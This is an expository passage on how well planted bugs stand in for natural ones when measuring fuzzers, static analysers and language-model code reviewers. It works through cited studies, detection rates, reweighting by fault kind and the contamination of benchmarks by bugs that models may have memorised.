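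The fairest comparison is in `file`, the utility that identifies file types. Two of its four natural bugs could be detected without AddressSanitizer, and the fuzzers found neither, although they found all 72 planted bugs. Two bugs are too few to estimate a rate. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* cites a later experiment in which improved versions of two fuzzers found three of the four natural bugs across all trials, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour trial. Natural bugs in `file` therefore seem much harder for a fuzzer to find than planted ones, but these results don't establish how much harder.

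#### Position and trigger

Bundt and colleagues think much of the difference comes from where the bugs are. They defined a program's *main path* as the steps between pieces of code that fuzzers typically discover within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were on this path or one step away from it, including all of those in `file`. To reach either of the two natural bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions off the main path.

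The team also ran the programs on inputs known to trigger the natural bugs and recorded which blocks of code executed. In sqlite, a database program, the fuzzers never reached 3,507 of those 10,454 blocks (34%). In `file`, they missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but some of the missed code lay behind a text comparison that the fuzzers couldn't satisfy. A fuzzer can therefore run nearly all the code involved in a bug and still be unable to trigger it.

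LAVA's triggers can also make a planted bug harder to find than a natural one. AFL, a widely used fuzzer that changes inputs largely at random, found 15 of 861 planted bugs in one set of day-long experiments. With a list of the constants in each program, it found 655. The list contained the numbers that LAVA compares with the input, so AFL could insert them without guessing. Natural bugs don't usually depend on one exact number at one place in the input, so neither AFL's 2% without the list nor its 76% with it is much help in predicting how it would do on natural bugs.

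Later versions of LAVA try to prevent this by making the trigger depend on three parts of the input. One bug in tcpdump appears only when

*x* × *y* − *z* = 0xe2d6e451

A fuzzer can avoid most of the arithmetic by setting *x* and *y* to zero, which leaves a comparison with a single number, but the change still made a big difference to some fuzzers. Angora, which tracks how the program uses each part of the input, typically found this bug in about 100 seconds. QSYM, which solves equations to find suitable inputs, took a little over two hours, and AFL took about three days.

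QSYM found the most planted bugs in 10 of the 16 contest programs, and four other fuzzers shared first place in the remaining six. The experiment doesn't show whether QSYM is also the best at finding natural bugs, because none of the eight fuzzers found any.

#### Putting old bugs back

Magma, the fuzzer benchmark described earlier, reduces several of these differences by putting real past bugs back into current code. A developer's mistake determined where each bug is and roughly what triggers it, so the bugs don't cluster around the path of a sample input or require an arbitrary number to trigger them. The experimenter still knows where the bugs are. But the code may have changed since a bug was fixed, and a new check elsewhere could prevent the bug from occurring. The experimenter therefore needs a new proof-of-concept input that triggers the bug in the current code before counting a miss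 as the fuzzer's failure.

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* describes Magma as high-quality but fairly small, because people have to prepare its bugs by hand. It also warns that known bugs may favour fuzzers similar to the ones that found them. If earlier fuzzers found most of the bugs in a collection, a new fuzzer that searches differently may get too little credit. Somebody has already found all of these bugs, so a high score on them doesn't mean that a fuzzer will find the bugs everyone has missed.

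### Rates and rankings

Planted faults were about as hard to detect as natural ones in Space but much easier in `file`. The methods of planting differ, and so do the natural faults. Testers found many of the faults in Space while the program was still in development, whereas `file` had been in OSS-Fuzz for years, so most of its easy bugs were probably gone. There is no reason to expect the same *k* for both. The invoice company might reasonably use mutants to estimate how many ordinary mistakes its tests catch in new code, though it should first compare the mutants with mistakes from its own records. It shouldn't use them to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain after release.

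A fuzzer's detection rate on LAVA-style bugs isn't a usable estimate of its rate on natural bugs. LAVA-style bugs sit near the main path, which makes the rate too high, but their exact triggers can make it too low for a simple fuzzer. The size of each effect depends on the program and the settings.

Rankings can survive such errors if the errors affect every tool about equally, but often they don't. In this invented example, fuzzer A is better at finding bugs near the main path and fuzzer B is better at finding distant ones:

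| | Fuzzer A | Fuzzer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs near the main path | 95% | 80% |
| Distant bugs | 5% | 30% |
| Planted set (90% near, 10% distant) | 86% | 75% |
| Natural set (20% near, 80% distant) | 23% | 40% |

Fuzzer A wins on the planted set and loses on the natural one, even though neither fuzzer's ability to find either kind of bug has changed. If B had also been better at finding bugs near the main path, it would have won with any mix of near and distant bugs. An experimenter who wants to rank fuzzers should therefore report results separately for near and distant bugs, and for exact and loose triggers. If one fuzzer wins in every group, its lead doesn't depend on the mix, although it may still depend on how closely the planted bugs in each group resemble natural ones.

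Test suites are easier to rank than fuzzers if the suites are the same size. The evidence from Just and Papadakis supports preferring a suite with a clearly higher mutant score, but a small difference in score is a poor reason to choose a suite.

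## Planted and natural faults compared by reading the code

AFL took about three days to trigger one of the planted bugs in tcpdump, but a person reading the source would notice the bug's comparison with 0xe2d6e451 at once. The missing ownership check is easier to find by testing than by reading. A test exposes it as soon as Bob requests Alice's invoice, but the handler looks ordinary to a reader, who has to know from other code that invoices are private.

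How hard a fault is to find by reading therefore depends little on how rarely it is triggered. It depends much more on whether the faulty lines look wrong and how much other code a reader has to understand to see the mistake. Experimenters have to measure *k* again for static analysers and language models, where *k* is the detection rate for natural faults divided by the rate for planted ones.

### Static analysers

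Many evaluations of static analysers use the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of test programs in C, C++ and Java that NIST distributes. Security experts wrote its faults by hand. Planted faults of this sort usually amount to a change in a single instruction, such as a loop that runs one step too far. Here is an invented example in the same style:

```c
char name[16];
for (int i = 0; i <= 16; i++)    // should be i < 16
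    name[i] = 'A';
```

An analyser only has to compare the size in the first line with the limit in the second.

In 2022, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested six analysers on 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 27 real programs. One of the vulnerabilities, from the XML library Libxml2, looks like this when shortened:

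```c
size_t size = strlen(str) + 1;
p = malloc(RESERVE_SIZE + size);
...
s = (char *) HDR_2_CLIENT(p);
strcpy(s, str);
```

If the string is long enough, the calculated size becomes too large to store and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory, and `strcpy` writes past the end of it. None of the six analysers flagged the line where the calculation first goes wrong. Three flagged later lines, including the `strcpy`. Flawfinder, the simplest tool, treats `strcpy` as suspicious because it has caused trouble in other programs.

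Lipp and colleagues counted detections by function, under four rules. The table gives the share of the 192 vulnerabilities that the analysers detected.

| What counts as a detection | Best single analyser | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| At least one affected function flagged | 53% | 70% |
| At least one flagged, with the right class of vulnerability | 30% | 43% |
| Every affected function flagged | 36% | 57% |
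| Every one flagged, with the right class | 20% | 31% |

Some of the combinations' detections came from flagging more code. Under the most lenient rule, the best combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the best single tool, but it flagged another 15% of the 55,203 functions, or roughly 8,300. Flagging that many extra functions at random would have caught at least 13 of the 90 vulnerabilities that the single tool missed.

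According to Lipp and colleagues, many studies using planted faults reported detection rates of around 80% for some analysers. In one such study, Infer, an analyser from Meta, found an average of 79% of the Juliet faults across four categories. On the real vulnerabilities, the best free analyser found about 30% under the most lenient rule, and Infer found fewer. By these figures, *k* for Infer is below about 0.4.

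The mix of faults explains only part of this difference. Infer doesn't check for two of the classes in the real set, but these contain 19 of the 192 vulnerabilities. Leaving them out raises the 30% ceiling to about 33%. The other 173 are still more varied than the four Juliet categories. The team also had to use a 2018 version of Infer because newer ones wouldn't run on the old system that some of the programs needed.

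Planting probably doesn't explain why Juliet's faults are easy to detect either. Of the 192 vulnerabilities, 111 were Magma's reinserted bugs, and the other 81 were still in the versions where they had originally occurred. Lipp and colleagues saw no difference in how well the analysers did on the two groups. A modest difference could have gone unnoticed, because the groups came from different programs and one analyser never finished on the largest set of natural faults. But a real mistake seems to stay hard to detect when an experimenter puts it back, which suggests that Juliet's faults are easy because of what they look like.

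Tests on planted faults may also rank analysers wrongly. In an earlier study on Juliet, the analyser Cppcheck outperformed Flawfinder, while Lipp and colleagues found the opposite on real vulnerabilities. They present this as a contrast between synthetic and real faults, but they also cite a study of real vulnerabilities in which Cppcheck detected 83.5% and Flawfinder 36.2%. That study counted a detection whenever a tool flagged the right file, so the scoring rule may partly explain the reversal.

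Java analysers show a similar drop. In *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose seven free or open-source tools from 161 candidates. The tools did well on synthetic tests but detected only 12.7% of the real vulnerabilities.

These results don't give a correction factor that applies to every analyser. NIST (2023) tested tools on both existing and injected bugs, and found that the tools' effectiveness varied significantly with the test program and the bug's class and complexity. Lipp and colleagues also saw large differences between classes. When they counted a detection only if the analyser reported the right class, the analysers together found just one vulnerability in each of the two worst-detected classes, which cover faulty control flow and unchecked input.

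Before language models were commonly used to review code, researchers also trained neural networks to label functions as vulnerable or sound. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* cites work showing that wrong labels and an unrealistic ratio of faulty to sound code can make these detectors look better than they are. A linear classifier beat VulDeePecker, probably with the help of superficial patterns that may be absent from real code.

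### CriticGPT and harder planted bugs

Planted faults aren't always easier to find than natural ones. OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written, and tested it on two sets of bugs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

For the planted set, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and wrote an explanation of each. The team asked them to check that an existing model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The natural set consisted of answers that ChatGPT had got wrong by itself. A contractor had already given each of these answers a low rating and described a clear problem with it.

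Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on the natural bugs. A preference depends partly on the critique it is compared with, so the higher figure doesn't show that CriticGPT was better at finding inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch, so the human critiques were less thorough, and that alone could have widened the models' lead. The preferences don't provide a detection rate for either set, or a value of *k*.

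The natural set left out every bug that the first contractor had overlooked, and the team's other results suggest that there were many. The team ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, then asked people to recheck the answers where it reported a problem. In 24% of those cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers working without a critique gave ratings that low to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Most of these tasks didn't involve code, but the results show why natural faults that somebody has already found may be easier to detect than natural faults in general.

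The experiment also showed a risk in training a monitor on planted faults. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from inserted bugs, and the basic version learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's, although McAleese and colleagues think a more cautious style and a smaller training budget contributed. The invoice company would run a similar risk if it kept adjusting its reviewer's prompt to raise the score on its 200 planted faults.

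### Two kinds of bug in the same circuits

Newer models make it possible to compare planted and natural faults in the same host code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on circuit designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. For each of 42 designs, it included a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had introduced by mistake, and a mutant with one operator changed. Models saw the specification and the whole module, one version at a time, and had to judge whether that version was correct. Because they saw the whole module, the two kinds of bug differed mainly in how they looked.

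| | Reviews | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural bugs | 504 | 28 | 94.4% |
| Mutants | 504 | 9 | 98.2% |

Although *k* is 0.96 in this experiment, the models missed natural bugs three times as often as mutants, and the misses matter more to someone who relies on a reviewer to keep faults out. Mahmud suggests that the models miss more natural bugs because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right.

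The evidence is limited because the 504 reviews of each kind cover only 42 designs, and one weak model may account for many of the misses. On a larger set of 114 natural and hand-written bugs, Llama 3.3 70B made 30 of the 59 misses by all 12 models. Still, ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than mutants.

These figures are also based on verdicts alone, so a model gets credit for rejecting a faulty design even for the wrong reason. The models rejected about a fifth of the correct versions of the same 42 designs. When Mahmud checked the explanations on the larger set, 94% of the detections named the real defect. However, Llama labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy and explained only 41% correctly.

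Mahmud's work also shows that natural faults need as much checking as planted ones. Six of his supposedly buggy designs behaved correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six had accounted for half of all the misses. Before he removed them, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, and all of those apparent misses came from three of the mislabelled designs. An experimenter who carefully confirms the planted faults but not the natural ones will underestimate *k*.

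#### A gap that mostly can't be interpreted

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger gap. The team compared five models on 100 mutations and 50 real pull requests, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of faults detected with the share of reports that are correct. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the mutations and 0.066 on the pull requests. The team concludes that synthetic tests can overstate ability by up to 12 times.

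The two sets differ in too many ways to support that conclusion. The mutation diffs had a median of 5 lines, and the real pull requests had a median of 117. All 48 diffs longer than 50 lines were real, and only two real ones were shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of planting.

The labels are a bigger problem. The real pull requests were repairs, and a program marked every block of code that a repair removed or changed as the location of a bug. This produced nearly five "bugs" per pull request, though some of the changes were probably just tidying up. Haiku reported an average of two problems per real pull request, so even if every report had been right, it could have matched only about 42% of the labels. The method description also doesn't mention reversing the repairs, so the models may have been reviewing code where the bug was already gone.

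Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku on a separate benchmark of 50 real pull requests, for which people had chosen the comments a reviewer should make. Its F1 was 0.364, more than five times its score on the automatically labelled pull requests. The projects and the judge also differed, but poor labels could easily explain much of the original gap.

### MalPR-Bench

The security benchmark in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, called MalPR-Bench, is more useful for the invoice company because many of its faults are missing permission checks. It contains 89 faulty pull requests and 50 repaired controls, from 44 repositories. The team scored each review of a faulty pull request in three ways:

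- **Verdict (*V*):** the reviewer blocks the pull request.
- **Identification (*I*):** the review describes the recorded vulnerability, including which behaviour it affects, which protection is missing or broken, and what could happen as a result. "Authorisation issue" would be too vague.
- **Evidence (*E*):** the review identifies the vulnerability and also points to the code that proves it.

A review that meets all three conditions counts as an *attributable block*:

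*A* = *V* and *I* and *E*

The team decided which answers were acceptable for each case before grading began. Two language models then graded each review on identification and evidence, without being shown which system had written it. People settled the cases where the two models disagreed and checked some of those where they agreed.

The same team built a reviewer, PRGuard, which proposes possible vulnerabilities and then checks each one against the repository. They developed it on 14 of the faulty pull requests and tested it on others, using either GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4-pro as the underlying model. The table shows three of the test groups.

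| Faulty pull requests | Model | Verdict | Identification | Evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 planted, with a protection visibly removed | GPT-5.5 | 26 | 37 | 26 | 26 |
| | DeepSeek | 33 | 37 | 34 | 33 |
| 7 planted, with one protection withheld from a repair | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 natural, from incomplete repairs in project histories | GPT-5.5 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
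| | DeepSeek | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

Both versions of PRGuard identified every removed protection but only three of the seven withheld ones. Chance probably doesn't explain this difference. If a version's four misses had fallen at random among the 44 planted cases, all four would have been withheld protections about once in 3,900 tries.

GPT-5.5 identified 74% of the natural faults and DeepSeek 63%, rates that fell between those for the two kinds of planted fault. If the team had planted only removals, *k* for identification with GPT-5.5 would have been 0.74, and the planted rate would have overstated performance on the natural faults. With only withheld protections, *k* would have been about 1.7, and the planted rate would have understated it. The two calculations differ only in the kind of planted fault, so a single value of *k* for "planted faults" would mean very little here.

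The exact values are uncertain because the groups are small and contain different cases. The 95% interval for three out of seven is 16% to 75%, which includes both rates on the natural faults. When the team reran PRGuard, identification with each model changed for two of the seven withheld protections.

The three scores also differ, which a single detection rate wouldn't show. GPT-5.5 identified all 37 removals but blocked only 26 of the pull requests and gave enough evidence in only 26. PRGuard blocks a pull request only if it classifies a vulnerability as proven, so a review could correctly describe the fault without stopping the merge. Of the 50 repaired controls, PRGuard blocked five with GPT-5.5 and four with DeepSeek.

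#### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The team also tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 natural faults: the 19 from project histories and 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found in real projects. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 pull requests (77%) but identified the vulnerability in only 16 (52%).

In one of the other eight, the pull request added a way to resume an interrupted task by sending its identifier. The code that looked up the task never checked which project it belonged to, so a user could resume a task from someone else's project and read the conversation stored with it. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed a secret, and fixing that problem would have left the stored conversations exposed.

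PRGuard with DeepSeek identified 22 of the same 31 vulnerabilities, and CodeRabbit identified 16. The whole difference comes from the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard itself had found using GPT-5.5. PRGuard with DeepSeek identified ten of those and CodeRabbit identified four. Each identified 12 of the other 19, which came from project histories. The team acknowledges that its method of choosing the 12 favours PRGuard.

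CodeRabbit didn't review the planted pull requests, so these results don't provide a *k* for it. But they give another reason to score explanations, as SecPRBench does. The share of blocks with the wrong explanation might differ between planted and natural faults, which would distort a *k* based on verdicts alone.

#### Comparing faults of the same kind

Grouping the faults in MalPR-Bench by kind changes the comparison between planted and natural ones. The team calls a fault *absence-type* if a reviewer must establish that the code lacks a protection it needs, and *present-type* if the reviewer can see the problem in the code or diff, as with an unsafe operation or a deleted check. All 37 removals are present-type, and all seven withheld protections are absence-type. Of the 19 natural faults, 14 are present-type and five are absence-type.

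The published totals are enough to work out how many pull requests PRGuard blocked in each group:

| | Planted | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Present-type, GPT-5.5 | 26 of 37 (70%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Present-type, DeepSeek | 33 of 37 (89%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Absence-type, GPT-5.5 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Absence-type, DeepSeek | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The numbers are so small that chance could explain every difference between planted and natural faults in the table. PRGuard may still be somewhat better or worse at detecting planted faults than natural ones of the same kind, and blocks are a cruder measure than identification. But the results are consistent with the kind of fault mattering more than whether somebody planted it. An experimenter who compared 37 deleted checks with a mixture of natural faults could easily attribute a difference to planting when it came from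 the kinds of fault being compared.

CodeRabbit's results on natural faults show the same contrast between the two types of fault. It identified 13 of the 17 present-type faults and 3 of the 14 absence-type ones. It identified none of the seven faults that required evidence from files the pull request hadn't touched, and six of those seven were absence-type. The need for evidence from untouched files can't fully explain the contrast, however. Among faults that a reviewer could establish from the touched files alone, CodeRabbit identified 13 of 16 present-type faults and 3 of 8 absence-type ones.

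PRGuard was much worse at catching missing protections when it saw only the diff. The team tested a diff-only version on the 12 absence-type faults in the table. It blocked one with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. The full version blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. It had extra review stages and stored guidance as well as more code, so the team can't say how much each contributed.

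Access to the whole repository may not be enough either. In seven cases, Codex, a general coding agent, could search the repository freely. It identified three of the four vulnerabilities whose evidence was in the files touched by the change. It identified none of the other three, whose evidence was in similar code elsewhere with no direct connection to the change, though it blocked the pull request in four of six runs.

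If the invoice company plants its 20 missing ownership checks in new handlers in a file where every other handler has the check, the reviewer could learn the rule from the surrounding code. The test might then be poor evidence of whether the reviewer would notice a missing check in a new handler in its own file. The company should put some of the 20 faults in handlers that have their own files and record, for each fault, where the reviewer would have to look to learn the rule.

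## From the planted rate to a claim about real faults

PRGuard identified every removed protection but fewer than half of the withheld ones, so its overall detection rate depended on how many of each its team had planted. An experimenter can correct for this if she knows how often each kind of fault occurs in real code.

### Reweighting by kind

Suppose a monitor detects 75% of planted memory faults and 50% of planted logic faults, which is close to the average for the eight models in SecPRBench. If 80% of the planted faults are memory faults, its overall detection rate is

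0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%

Perhaps only 30% of the faults are memory faults in the code where the monitor will be working. With that mix, the rate is

0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 50% = 57.5%

The monitor is just as good at each kind as before, but the second mix has more of the kind it often misses. In general, if kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of real faults and the monitor detects a share *dᵢ* of the planted faults of that kind, then

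estimated rate = *w₁d₁* + *w₂d₂* + … + *wₙdₙ*

Reweighting usually makes the estimate less precise. If the experimenter planted 160 memory faults and 40 logic faults, the original estimate of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The reweighted estimate of 57.5% has a margin of about 11 points, because the 40 logic faults now account for 70% of the weight. If she had planted 60 memory faults and 140 logic faults, the reweighted estimate's margin would have been about 7 points.

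The weights have to come from similar code. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system the security company Palo Alto Networks used to search 3,915 open-source projects. Its findings in C and C++ were mostly memory faults, while broken access control dominated in PHP, Java and Python. Weights taken from C projects would therefore be a bad choice for the invoice company's Python application.

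If the experimenter never planted a kind of fault, she has no detection rate for it. Say real faults are 25% memory faults, 60% logic faults and 15% race conditions, and she planted no race conditions. The first two kinds contribute 48.75 percentage points to the estimate of the overall detection rate. Race conditions could add anything from 0 to 15, so the overall rate is between about 49% and 64%. She could get a single number, 57%, by leaving out race conditions and rescaling the other weights, but she would be assuming that the monitor detects race conditions as often as it detects the other faults on average.

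Reweighting also fails if the planted faults of one kind are easier or harder to catch than the real ones. Suppose half the planted logic faults are visibly deleted checks, of which the monitor catches 80%, and half are checks missing from new code, of which it catches 20%. The monitor then catches 50% of planted logic faults, the figure used above. If only a fifth of real logic faults are deletions, the monitor will catch 32% of real logic faults, and the estimate for the 30/70 mix falls from 57.5% to about 45%. The experimenter could treat deletions and omissions as separate kinds, but the faults within each might also differ. Every split also leaves fewer faults in each group, and a company's records may not contain the information needed to weight the groups.

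Medical researchers have studied the same problem since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a test's accuracy could differ between groups of patients, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) where the disease is rarer. Tuberculosis researchers, for example, often recruit people who come to a clinic with symptoms. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* warns that such symptoms tend to accompany the bacterial burden and inflammation that tests detect. Sensitivity may therefore fall substantially when health workers screen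 a whole community. These patients all have the same disease, so reweighting by disease wouldn't correct the estimate.

### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

To learn whether real faults are harder to detect than planted ones of the same kind, the invoice company has to run its reviewer on real faults. The most relevant are those its own developers have made.

In November 2026, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri reported a test of this sort that they had built at Airbnb. They used confirmed vulnerabilities from bug bounty reports, hired penetration testers and Airbnb's own security engineers. Each had a ticket linked to its fix, so the vulnerability should have been present just before the fix merged and absent just after.

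The researchers gave the models two tasks. In the first, a model reviewed the pull request that had introduced a vulnerability. A language model proposed the likely pull request for each ticket, and one of the researchers checked it, which left 40 cases. This task excluded faults that took several pull requests to create, such as when one adds vulnerable code behind a disabled feature and another enables the feature. In the second task, a model searched the repository as it stood just before the repair. This task had 49 cases because it didn't require finding the original pull request.

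GPT-5.5 then judged whether a developer acting on the findings would have substantially mitigated the known vulnerability. The table gives the share of cases where it answered yes, with 95% intervals. The "revised" rows come from a second run, after GPT-5.5 read records of the failures and suggested changes to the reviewing prompt.

| Model and prompt | 40 pull requests | 49 repositories |
|---|---|---|
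| GPT-5.5, original | 52.5% (38% to 67%) | 61.2% (47% to 74%) |
| GPT-5.5, revised | 57.5% (42% to 72%) | 67.3% (53% to 79%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, original | 32.5% (20% to 48%) | 71.4% (58% to 82%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, revised | 30.0% (18% to 45%) | 69.4% (56% to 81%) |
| Opus 4.7, original | 17.5% (9% to 32%) | 36.7% (25% to 51%) |
| Opus 4.7, revised | 17.5% (9% to 32%) | 44.9% (32% to 59%) |

The paper's abstract reports the revised figures for the leading model in each task. The original figures are safer to use because the revisions drew on the same vulnerabilities the models were then retested on. The changes were also too small to rule out chance.

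GPT-5.5 did best on pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 on repositories, but the evidence for these rankings is weak. After Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri corrected for making seven comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests remained significant. Their test treated the models' results as unrelated samples, although all three models reviewed the same faults. A fault-by-fault comparison, such as the McNemar test, might have resolved more of the comparisons.

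The judge's verdicts also make GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet less certain. The judge returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's pull-request reviews but only one of GPT-5.5's, and an unknown didn't count as a detection. If all seven were detections, Sonnet's rate would be 50%, almost level with GPT-5.5's. The judge was also GPT-5.5, so it was grading its own model's reviews, and the researchers hadn't checked its verdicts against people's on a large scale.

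#### Why the two tasks gave different rates

Sonnet's rate on repositories was more than twice its rate on pull requests, but the prompts differed too much for this to show that searching a repository is easier. For pull requests, the models had instructions to report only problems that the change introduced, and to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. Between 74% and 90% of each model's misses on this task were empty reports. For repositories, the prompt included worked examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb and an instruction to check the permissions on every entry point. The models also started from a list of modified files. If the repair later changed those same files, the list was a strong hint about where to look.

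Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 pull requests without opening a single file. Most of these were small changes, such as a new feature flag or a single altered parameter. The invoice company would not discover this weakness with its planted faults, because each one comes with a whole new feature. The company should add some one-line changes to the test.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found weaknesses that all three models shared, including resource exhaustion and errors in business logic. GPT-5.5 had its own weakness with unsafe loading of YAML data, which could let an attacker run code. In three cases it read a file that did this and reported nothing. Three natural faults are enough to suggest a blind spot, and planting 20 more of the same kind would be a good way to confirm it.

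#### What Airbnb's rates leave open

A rate measured on natural faults also depends on the mix of faults chosen for the sample. Permission faults were heavily over-represented in Airbnb's records, which the researchers attribute to how people had found the vulnerabilities. Before sampling, they separated the permission faults from the others, and they say they chose the proportions partly by judgement.

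Each model reviewed each case once with each prompt, and a repeat run could give a different rate. The study has no false-alarm rate, because an extra finding might be a real vulnerability that nobody had reported. When Sonnet missed the known fault in a repository, it still reported five other problems on average. In one such case, the ticket concerned an endpoint (an address where the service answers requests) that exposed private messages, and Sonnet reported missing permission checks on five related endpoints.

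All the code came from one company, and the researchers say the order of the models may differ elsewhere. They also didn't plant any faults, so the study can't provide a value of *k* for others to use.

### Bugs that a model may remember

Airbnb's code is private, so the models probably hadn't seen its vulnerabilities in training. Researchers who use public bugs have to check whether the models saw them in training. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes a test on logic bugs, which occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave.

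Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the test, which used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model received the unrepaired code and submitted inputs intended to reveal a bug. It got credit if an input produced different results in the unrepaired and repaired versions. Each method had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run, and one success in any run was enough for credit.

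The model had to work out which rule the code broke in the blind trials, while the researchers told it the rule in the informed trials. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered the following numbers of bugs.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model argues informally that the code is correct, and looks for where the argument fails | 8 | 21 |
| The model directs a symbolic-execution engine | 0 | 2 |
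| The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

The blind result for code review, 11 of 21, is a detection rate of 52%, with an interval of 32% to 72%. A single run would probably have found fewer. The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug. With 1,000 inputs, one could succeed by luck, but the fuzzer found nothing in the blind trials, so lucky hits were probably rare.

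Code review found 20 bugs when the rule was supplied, up from 11 without it. Working out the rule may be the hardest part of finding a bug, so a prompt that names the kind of fault planted could inflate the detection rate just as much.

#### Testing for memory

Anthropic's researchers tried blind code review with nine models. Of 21 bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. To learn whether the newer models were remembering the bugs, the researchers asked each model about all 21 without showing it any code. They also asked about invented bugs as controls.

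Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the real bugs. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often, so those three are weak evidence of real recall. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least 8 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024 and at most 1 of the 11 disclosed afterwards. For these models, a detection rate on old public bugs might partly measure memory.

No model recalled nine of the bugs. Separating those from the other 12 gives these results for code review:

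| Model | 12 bugs that at least one model recalled | 9 bugs that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 10 | 5 |

Mythos 5.2 found 83% of the first group of bugs and 56% of the second, which consists of nine bugs that no model could name when asked. Memory could explain the gap, but Opus 4.5 also did worse on the second group, and it had recalled none of the bugs in either. The nine may be harder to find, or the difference may be due to chance, since the interval for five out of nine runs from 27% to 81%. The improvement from no bugs to five within the second group is better evidence that newer models have become more capable, because none of the models could name those bugs. Memory may still have played a part, since a model might recognise the code around a bug that it can't recall from a question.

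Freshly planted faults can't be in the training data, so an experimenter who uses them doesn't have to throw away most of her cases. That advantage lasts only as long as she keeps the faults out of public repositories and other likely training data.

### Known faults are the ones somebody found

Tests on natural faults contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed, including the 23 in SecPRBench that all eight models missed. Faults that nobody has found yet are probably harder to detect on average.

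Suppose an application has had 100 natural faults, half of them easy to find and half hard. Past testing found 80% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. A new reviewer detects 90% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones.

| Faults | Easy | Hard | New reviewer's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by past testing | 40 | 5 | 82% |
| Not yet found | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 55% |

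The company can measure only the 82%. The relevant figure is the 55% if it wants the reviewer to catch new faults as developers make them, and the 33% if it wants to search old code that has already been tested.

The bias can go the other way if the new reviewer is good at finding what earlier methods missed. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses to search V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities and BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45, with an overlap of 25%. This comparison tends to underestimate overlap, which was roughly 60% in dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Even at 60%, a test set made only from the fuzzer's discoveries would give BigSleep no credit for the vulnerabilities that only a language model can find.

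NOVA's results suggest that public records may contain only a tiny part of the vulnerabilities that exist. Palo Alto Networks reports 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 85 matched anything already documented, and only 8% were in categories that fuzzers usually handle. According to Help Net Security, the company hasn't named the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. Anthropic's smaller test also suggests that many bugs are unrecorded. While looking for the 21 known bugs, the models found 316 others in the old versions of the same programs. Help Net Security reports that 189 of these were already fixed or known to the maintainers, leaving 127 that were apparently new, though a language model did the checking.

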